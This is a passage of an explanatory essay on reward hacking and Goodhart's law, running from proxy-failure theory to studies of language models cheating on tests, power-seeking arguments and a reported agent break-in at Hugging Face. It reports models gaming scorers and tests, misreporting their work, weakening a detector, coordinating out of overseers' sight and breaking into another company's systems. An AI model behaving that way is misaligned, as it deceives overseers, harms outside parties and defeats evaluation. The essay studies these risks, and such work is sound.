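This is mildly reassuring about those two models. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The reward models were also small by current standards. Other researchers have found true performance falling as training raised a reward model's score, which light-tailed, independent errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that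 whatever earns an answer an undeserved score also makes it worse.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Random error is only one reason why a high score may mislead. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

- *Regressional*: selecting for the score also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but less exceptional as players than they are in height.
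- *Extremal*: the search reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings stop being a good guide to wind damage.
- *Causal*: acting on the measure changes its relationship with the goal. Someone might use wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and then build so many that they slow the wind.
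- *Adversarial*: somebody with different aims exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The kinds of failure overlap. When a teacher alters grades to improve a school's results, the failure is causal if the teacher chose the measure and adversarial if someone else did. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection is fair as history, since Goodhart's pattern broke down when policy changed, but regressional error still matters to anyone choosing among imperfectly scored options.

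It is also the easiest kind to correct, as *Embedded Agency* points out, because a statistician can discount a score for its likely error. Someone who knew that the error in the first table was Cauchy would choose options scoring about 2.5 and ignore those scoring 100. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because data from the ordinary range are a poor guide to what happens outside it.

### Measures that can never mislead

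A more ambitious solution would be a proxy that can be improved in any way without lowering the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether such a proxy exists. It compares *policies*, which are rules for how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. A proxy and a true reward function are *hackable* if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

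They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one, though it sometimes scores the two equally.

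This no longer holds when a robot can act randomly. One robot might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. The first has an expected score of 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second has an expected score of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are nearly unavoidable. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of policies considered must contain an *open set*, which means roughly that somewhere in the set the action probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. Two reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if one of them is *trivial*, giving every policy the same value, or they are *equivalent*,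 ranking all the policies in the same order. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

Later summaries often get the definition of hackability wrong, and even the paper's own abstract leaves out the case where the two rewards are equivalent. The abstract says that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one is constant, but a proxy that doubles the true reward is also unhackable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the definition as covering cases where optimising the proxy strictly reduces the true reward. The definition requires only that switching between some pair of policies would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, whether or not training would ever make that switch.

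Skalse and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the true reward. The cleaning robot that doesn't toss coins is an example. Such a proxy may still be hard to find, or of little use.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" acknowledges that its definition is arguably too strict. The definition counts a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable if the robot would score lower on it by solving climate change, even though training would never produce that behaviour. It also treats tiny and enormous losses alike. The theorem therefore shows that it is unreasonable to demand a simplified proxy that can never mislead, but it does not estimate how often or how badly proxies mislead.

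Whether errors in a measure defeat the goal under strong selection depends on which outputs are mis-scored. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) singles out bad outputs that score higher than the best output, since maximising the score can then lead to reward hacking. A bad output with a middling score can slow training by keeping the model near it for a while, but the model doesn't settle on it in the end.

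### Whether anyone can check in advance

A proxy is reasonably safe to optimise hard when very large errors are rarer than very large true values and don't fall mainly on bad options. Both conditions have to hold among the options the search reaches, including after the system starts to change its surroundings. A narrow task with a small number of known options may meet these conditions, and someone can confirm this by checking every option, but a model that can write any text or take any action has far too many options to check.

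Random sampling is a poor substitute for a strong search, because it can easily miss the rare mistake that the search finds, as in Cross and colleagues' model. If one answer in a million were badly overrated, a sample of 30,000, the number Kwa and colleagues used, would have about a 3% chance of including one. Testers therefore need to search about as hard as the system will and to know the true value of what they find.

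Developers can check for the breaking point during optimisation, even though Maier and colleagues are largely right that nobody can predict it beforehand. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), suggests using one proxy to select options and a second, with independent errors, to estimate how good they are. In the Cauchy example, a second measurement of the options scoring 100 would usually come out near zero, showing that their high scores were mostly error.

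A second measure is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Two reward models trained on the same people's judgements may both score flattery highly, and if developers start selecting on both scores, neither remains an independent check. Paying experts to examine a few of the selected options avoids some of these problems, provided the experts can recognise a good result and finish before anything irreversible happens.

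## What trained systems do when the score and the task come apart

Mathematics can show what a strong search would do with a flawed score, but the argument also depends on real trained systems behaving this way, and doing so more as they become more capable. Researchers have looked for this in simulated drivers, in language models that learn from human judgements and, since 2025, in models that write software. In these tests, unlike most of the tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a system can score well without doing what the researchers want.

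Many of the systems exploit the gap between the score and the task at least some of the time. This has three plausible explanations, which lead to different expectations about stronger systems.

- *A flaw in the test.* The score accepts some bad work, so any process that keeps high-scoring results will keep some of it.
- *A habit learned in training.* Certain tricks earned reward during training, and the system repeats them in similar situations, even when they gain nothing.
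- *A goal of scoring well.* The system works out what will score highest and does that. It will use methods it has never practised, and drop a trick that would lower the score.

A student who pads every essay because earlier teachers rewarded length has a habit, and will keep padding for a teacher who dislikes it. A student who finds out how each teacher marks and writes accordingly has the goal of scoring well. More than one explanation can be true of the same trained system. Fixing the score removes a flaw in it but may leave a habit in place. The possibility closest to the classic argument is a system with the goal of scoring well, which has a reason to look for a way around every fix.

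### Boats, traffic and epidemics

The best-known early case dates from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the boat circled, hitting the same few targets whenever they reappeared. The flaw in the score is enough to explain this behaviour, because the agent had no concept of a race.

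Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit such flaws more. They designed nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the faulty rewards, then judged them by the intended ones. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

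One of the sudden changes happened where cars join a motorway. Pan and colleagues wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller neural networks let the joining cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the joining cars completely. To see why this scores well, suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 travel at 55 miles per hour. If it stays where it is, the other 20 travel at 60, and the average rises to 57 even though the waiting car never completes its journey.

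Anyone who had tested only the smaller networks would have expected the larger ones to behave well. Checking the correlation between the faulty and intended rewards would not have revealed the problem either, because in most of the cases it was still strong, even for fully trained agents.

The count of five failures depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true goal. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true goal was defined as the expected cost to a poorer patient. In the epidemic simulation, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the reward ignored the political damage. Greater capability helped in one version of the game Riverraid, where agents were rewarded for surviving while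 shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks survived longer and so earned more points.

The experiments are good evidence that a more capable agent can do serious harm under a reward that was harmless with a weaker one. They don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose the flaws in the rewards. They also don't show whether the agents had learned a habit or a goal, because each agent was tested on the same reward it was trained on.

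### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as optimisation continues. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons.

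They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the gold score well. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

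best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at the start, and β how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, but it also predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

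The best-of-n gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-n is about log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the formula gives a gold score for any number of answers, *n*. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
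| 150 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, but a better one than taking the first answer. With these values, the whole gain would disappear at about 24 million answers. The decline is gradual, and a developer who stopped anywhere between ten and a thousand answers would get at least 83% of the best possible gain.

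Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores. Increasing the language model itself from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This doesn't fit a simple rule that more capable systems exploit their proxies more. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and both may have been able to write the overrated answers easily, whereas Pan's smaller networks may not have been able to find a way to exploit their proxy.

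Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. To get even that, developers would have to let the KL divergence double as well. The formula accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. If it holds more widely, collecting more human feedback is a slow way to make a proxy safe to optimise harder.

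In both studies the "truth" was another model's opinion, which a proxy may learn more easily than the judgements of people, who disagree with one another and change their minds. But the cause is unusually clear in the best-of-n results, because the language model learns nothing. It writes the same answers as before, and a program picks the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score therefore falls because the proxy overrates some answers, not because of any habit or goal in the language model.

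### What a single score leaves out

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis as a general explanation of reward hacking. People want many things from an answer, such as truth, safety and a suitable tone, but a reward model or a set of tests reduces them to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. For instance, a test that checks only the final result can't distinguish a valid proof from an invented argument that reaches the same conclusion. Optimisation favours whichever is easier to produce. When developers adjust the evaluator and the system in turn, the two may also end up with the same blind spots.

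The survey sorts exploits by what they take advantage of:

- surface features that tend to accompany good answers, such as length or politeness
- shortcuts in reasoning, such as guessing the answer and making up the steps
- the biases of the particular judge
- the surroundings, such as the files that contain the tests.

It predicts that systems will move down this list as they become more capable. This is plausible because rewriting a test file takes more skill than writing a longer answer, but the list alone is not evidence that systems progress this way.

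Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a single number can rank every answer correctly, as the proxy that doubled the true reward did. Compression causes trouble only when it makes the proxy misrank answers that the system can produce, so the survey goes too far in calling reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of compression.

Wahi compares three ways a system can come to exploit its score: training, selection among answers, and changes to the standing instructions in its prompt. The comparison is theoretical and includes no new experiments on language models. Selection can only return something the model would already have written, so it is unlikely to find a rare mistake unless it chooses from a very large number of answers. Training can turn an answer the model hardly ever gave into its usual one.

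Editing a prompt can also raise a score without improving performance on the task. In Wahi's example from a working system that looked for defects, a revised prompt copied vocabulary that an AI judge tended to pass. The share of the system's explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. People can read a prompt more easily than the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but they may still fail to predict the effect of a small change in wording. A large change can be harmless if the score stays accurate, while a tiny one can be enough to exploit a flaw, as in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case.

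### Models that know what the user wants

Current language models can usually tell what people want from a task, whereas the boat agent could not have known that people wanted it to finish the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how such models behaved when METR, an organisation that tests AI models' capabilities, gave them difficult programming and research tasks.

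In one task, METR asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast program for a calculation. The program searched the scoring software for the answer, which the software had already worked out, and returned it without doing the calculation. It also disabled part of the timing system, so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time.

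METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every attempt. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the entire scoring program, though the tasks were also harder and ran on different software. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

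METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times with o3. Telling the model not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, made almost no difference. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR accepts that this story probably looked artificial to the model. People who tried METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which a few did.

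These results show that o3 didn't cheat simply because it misunderstood the task. They don't show whether it cheated out of habit or in pursuit of a goal. METR notes that the model gets no reward for doing well on an evaluation, so any tendency to cheat there must come from earlier training. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. This looks like a habit from training environments where such files existed. But a system pursuing a high score might also look for the file if it estimated a fair chance that it existed.

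In another 2025 study, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that reasoning models exploited flaws in coding tasks during training, when a habit would form. METR cites their work for the more troubling result that if developers use a second model to catch cheating and penalise the first when it is caught, strong training can lead to cheating that the second model misses. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because the penalty removes only detected cheating, but people relying on the system face the same practical problem whether or not the model intends to deceive.

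### Tests that only a cheat can pass

METR had to examine individual attempts to decide which were cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this difficulty by giving models programming tasks that cannot be passed honestly. For example, if the instructions ask for a function that should return 2, the researchers change the test to require 3. A model can then pass only by writing a program that breaks the instructions or by interfering with the test.

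Each task has two versions. One changes the expected result of a single test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The tasks include 349 repairs to real software from the SWE-bench benchmark and 103 self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench. In the main experiments, the models' prompts included instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

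GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9% of the self-contained problems with one altered test. One of its methods was to create an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two tests requiring different text would both pass. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the rate can fall as models improve.

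On self-contained problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so prioritising the tests may have been a reasonable reading of the prompt. Wording had less effect on the software repairs, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

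Zhong and colleagues also gave models a way to report a problem and end the task. This cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software repairs from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A system with a fixed goal of passing the tests would have no reason to report a problem when it could cheat instead, so the drop is evidence against that explanation for most of GPT-5's and o3's cheating here. The drop fits better with a goal of pleasing whoever reads the result, since a reader might also welcome a report, or with a habit of always submitting something that passes, which a clear alternative can interrupt.

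On the software repairs, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than of harder ones, although one might expect them to cheat mainly when the honest work is too hard. Failure still had some effect, as letting models try again after a failed test raised the average rate of cheating on the contradictory repairs from 33% to 38%.

### What reinforcement learning adds

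*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares models before and after the training that supposedly causes the problem, which none of the studies above does. It uses four pairs of openly available models. The second model in each pair was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The paper tests the models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming.

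In one setting, the model handles customer complaints and must send every customer a link for rating its service. The researchers measured how much more often it left out the link when the customer was angry. In another, the model sorts a user's email, including a colleague's message recommending a better email assistant. The researchers compared how often it told the user to ignore that message and how often it did so when the message recommended replacing a different tool. These comparisons let the researchers distinguish attempts to protect a rating from ordinary carelessness.

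The further training increased the rate of exploitation in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. For example, a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

We would expect that pattern from a habit, since the training concentrated on mathematics and programming. But a habit of tampering with programming tests doesn't obviously explain withholding a rating link from an angry customer. The training may have taught the models something more general, such as paying attention to how others will judge their work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the increase comes from exploits that earned reward and how much from the style of reasoning that the training encourages. Some of the increase may also come from greater skill, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress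 on complicated tasks to cheat.

They also tested well-known commercial models, and in most of the eight settings every model showed some exploitation. Grok 4 had the highest overall rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Even a model with a low rate could exploit a task quite deliberately. In a data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing. It read the scoring program, which checked little more than the format, and then made up a summary.

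Every model cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the increase was often small, and each model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced cheating. Cheating may be partly a reflex, which more time to think might reduce, and partly something models reason their way to, which more time might increase.

Researchers could distinguish more sharply between a habit and a goal of scoring well by teaching a model one trick in training, then changing the scoring so that the old trick lowers the score and a new one raises it. A model with a habit would keep using the old trick, while a model with the goal would switch. Researchers would need to know exactly what the model had been rewarded for, which companies rarely publish for their most capable models.

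### When cheating decides the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not reliably measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, because the model cheated. METR was trying to find its *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software.

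| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

An invented example shows why it matters how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the time horizon is longer. If METR excludes the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the time horizon is exactly 16 hours. Excluding cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

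According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest of three estimates puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. OpenAI also acknowledges in its safety document for the model, quoted by R&D World, that the model cheated on tasks and made up research results.

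In some cases, the model cheated by seeking out the tests or answers. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A model that searches for the scoring method behaves more like one that aims to score well than does the boat agent, or a model that returns an answer it happens to see. But models may also practise these searches in training, and METR warns that the wording of its tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. The results show a strong tendency to get high scores on programming tests by any available method, but they don't establish that the model cares about scores in its other work.

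### Whether more capable models cheat more

Capability affects a model's ability to cheat more clearly than its tendency to cheat. A model has to understand a scoring program before it can exploit it, so models that program better will find exploits that weaker ones miss. Pan's larger networks and many of the stronger models in *ImpossibleBench* fit this pattern. Whether a model uses an exploit seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions, which would explain why newer Claude models cheated less than an older one and why GPT-5 mostly stopped when it had another way to end the task.

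The evidence therefore supports a narrower concern about how companies currently improve their models, rather than a general law that cheating increases with capability. Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks raises capability, and in all four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, it also raised exploitation. Companies have commercial reasons to reduce the problem, because customers don't want software that only appears to work. But they also have reasons to continue this training, since it produces much of the improvement they sell.

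A falling rate of detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. Many detection methods rely on the model's own description of what it is doing. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tested a small detector on records of agents that had cheated after researchers prompted them to. It caught 83% of the cheating when it could read the agents' reasoning, with false alarms on 5% of honest attempts. When they removed the reasoning, it caught 9%. A version trained on the agents' actions alone caught 23%.

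For this reason, METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so obvious, and said that it might worry more if later models showed much less. The warning is sensible, but it risks making any result look like bad news. Tests like *ImpossibleBench* partly solve this problem, because a pass is evidence of cheating, whatever the model writes about its reasons. If models stopped passing such tests but still did well on the solvable versions, that would be much stronger evidence of improvement than a drop in the misconduct that monitors catch. Researchers would still need to check that the models had not simply learned to recognise impossible tasks as tests.

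## Whether pursuit of a proxy extends to power, oversight and real systems

When a model cheats on a programming test, the harm is limited to the test. To cause wider harm, it would have to act beyond the task, gain the means to continue and obstruct people who could correct it. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to do these things. Since then, researchers have tried to prove this argument, produced something like the behaviour in a laboratory and investigated an incident in which AI agents broke into another company's systems.

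### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formal result. It concerns optimal policies, meaning behaviour that earns as much reward as the environment allows.

A small decision tree illustrates the idea. An agent can let people switch it off permanently, or it can stay on and then settle permanently into one of three states, A, B or C. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the final state matters. Suppose the four final states (off, A, B and C) have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1, but we don't know which has which. There are 24 ways to assign them.

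| Final state worth 10 | Best first move | Number of assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Allow shutdown | 6 |
| A | Stay on | 6 |
| B | Stay on | 6 |
| C | Stay on | 6 |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 cases, because being off is a single outcome, while staying on leaves three outcomes open.

Turner and colleagues prove, roughly, that if one choice leads to a set of lasting outcomes that includes a copy of everything another choice leads to, at least as many ways of assigning reward favour the larger set as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, so avoiding immediate death is best under most reward functions, including many that look nothing like the game's real score.

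They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that cared only about its reward at the next step would be equally likely to choose either move, because each leads to just one next state. The theorems also cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect their main conclusions to carry over but haven't proved it.

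"Most" here means most ways of assigning rewards to states, with each way counted equally, but developers don't assign rewards at random. If a developer succeeds in making "off" the best state whenever people ask for it, the agent is in one of the six cases that favour shutdown, and the other eighteen are irrelevant. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments applies here too, and Turner has since criticised such arguments himself.

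The theorem also applies to more than shutdown. It implies that an optimal robot will tend not to stay forever in any particular spot, such as the centre of a room, because it could be in so many other places. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they say they don't yet understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

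### What randomly chosen desires would favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants one of the classic argument's most doubtful assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires were picked at random, and asks what we could predict about its choices.

He first separates two claims that people often confuse: that power would be useful to Sia if it had some, and that seeking power would be worthwhile. A billion pounds would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take most of their time and probably fail. If Sia's only goal were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would just delay the delivery.

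Gallow proves that when two options have different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. But he finds some biases in longer or more complicated decisions, where Sia would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last bias agrees with the decision tree, where Sia would have a 75% chance of staying on.

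But the option that leaves more choices for later can also be the one that risks Sia's survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Suppose there are at most three rounds. Sia has four plans: take the safe option in the first, second or third round, or never take it. Three of the four begin with Russian roulette, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it has a 75% chance of starting by risking its existence. This is the same reasoning that favoured staying on in the decision tree.

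Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. This is a good reply to the view that rationality alone makes an agent seek power. It is less reassuring about real systems, because he assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one possible world from how much it likes any other. Someone who knew that Sia loved a world with 1,000 paperclips couldn't guess that it would also like one with 1,001. Goals that come from training are likely to be much more orderly, and extra resources help an agent whose goal is to get more of the same thing. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want.

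Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the tendency that Gallow finds most plausible, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. Countries also seek power, but they don't usually try to obliterate all their competitors, perhaps partly because they care at least a little about the people in those countries. An AI system would show restraint for this reason only if training gave it some concern for people, though that concern would not have to be perfect.

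### Taking control of the reward

The pause letter cites a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, which describes a more direct route from a proxy to power. In its hypothetical example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 to indicate how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and a computer gives it to an agent as its reward.

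The agent's past rewards may have depended on the number on the box or on the number the camera saw. Both explanations fit all the evidence until something comes between the box and the camera. The agent could test them by holding a card with "1" written on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent thinks the explanations equally likely, it should expect an average reward of 0.8 with the card and 0.6 without. The card works, and the agent learns that it can get full reward without improving the world.

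From then on, it has a reason to stop anyone from removing the card. No defence is completely secure, so an agent that acts to make its future reward as certain as possible can always use more resources. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would end up competing with people for those resources and, if advanced enough, would probably win.

The argument requires an agent that plans for reward far into the future, takes the unintended explanation seriously and can test it with little effort. It doesn't show that training produces such an agent. If Turner is right that reinforcement learning usually instils goals other than reward, a trained system could understand the trick with the card without being motivated to use it.

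### From cheating on code to other misconduct

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic looked for a link between reward hacking and more serious misconduct. They started with a model trained to predict text and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew allowed this kind of cheating.

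The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for other misconduct, which nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims behind a harmless answer. When they asked for help with a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program in 12% of attempts. It also cooperated with fictional people who had malicious plans. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

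There are good reasons not to treat these rates as estimates for commercial models. The researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would be rewarded, and many of the tests of its misconduct were artificial scenarios. A company might well also notice a model that cheated so often. But Anthropic had used these tasks itself, and other models discover such cheats without reading about them first.

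The study supports the worry that AI systems will undermine oversight more than it supports the usual explanation, that they would do so to achieve their goals. Weakening the detector brought the model no reward in training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely kept the misconduct from spreading, even though the model still cheated. If it had weakened the detector to get higher scores, this permission should have made little difference. More likely, the model learned to behave like the sort of system that breaks rules. Such a habit would have unusually wide effects and could damage oversight even without a plan to gain power.

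### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of their behaviour. Three outside researchers wrote it after spending six days on OpenAI's premises.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent is given a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough compute to run for days. About 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual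 safeguards for the test.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but some that had been given impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in shared infrastructure. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. According to METR, they could then have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected, and they went into Hugging Face's systems partly to look for clues about it.

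METR judged that understanding the scorer seemed to matter more to the agents than finding answers in Hugging Face's datasets, the simpler motive given in early reports such as Fortune's in July (Fortune, 2026). METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

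Those figures are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and they relied for their analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. They also had no access to the research model.

### A score, a test or a wider goal

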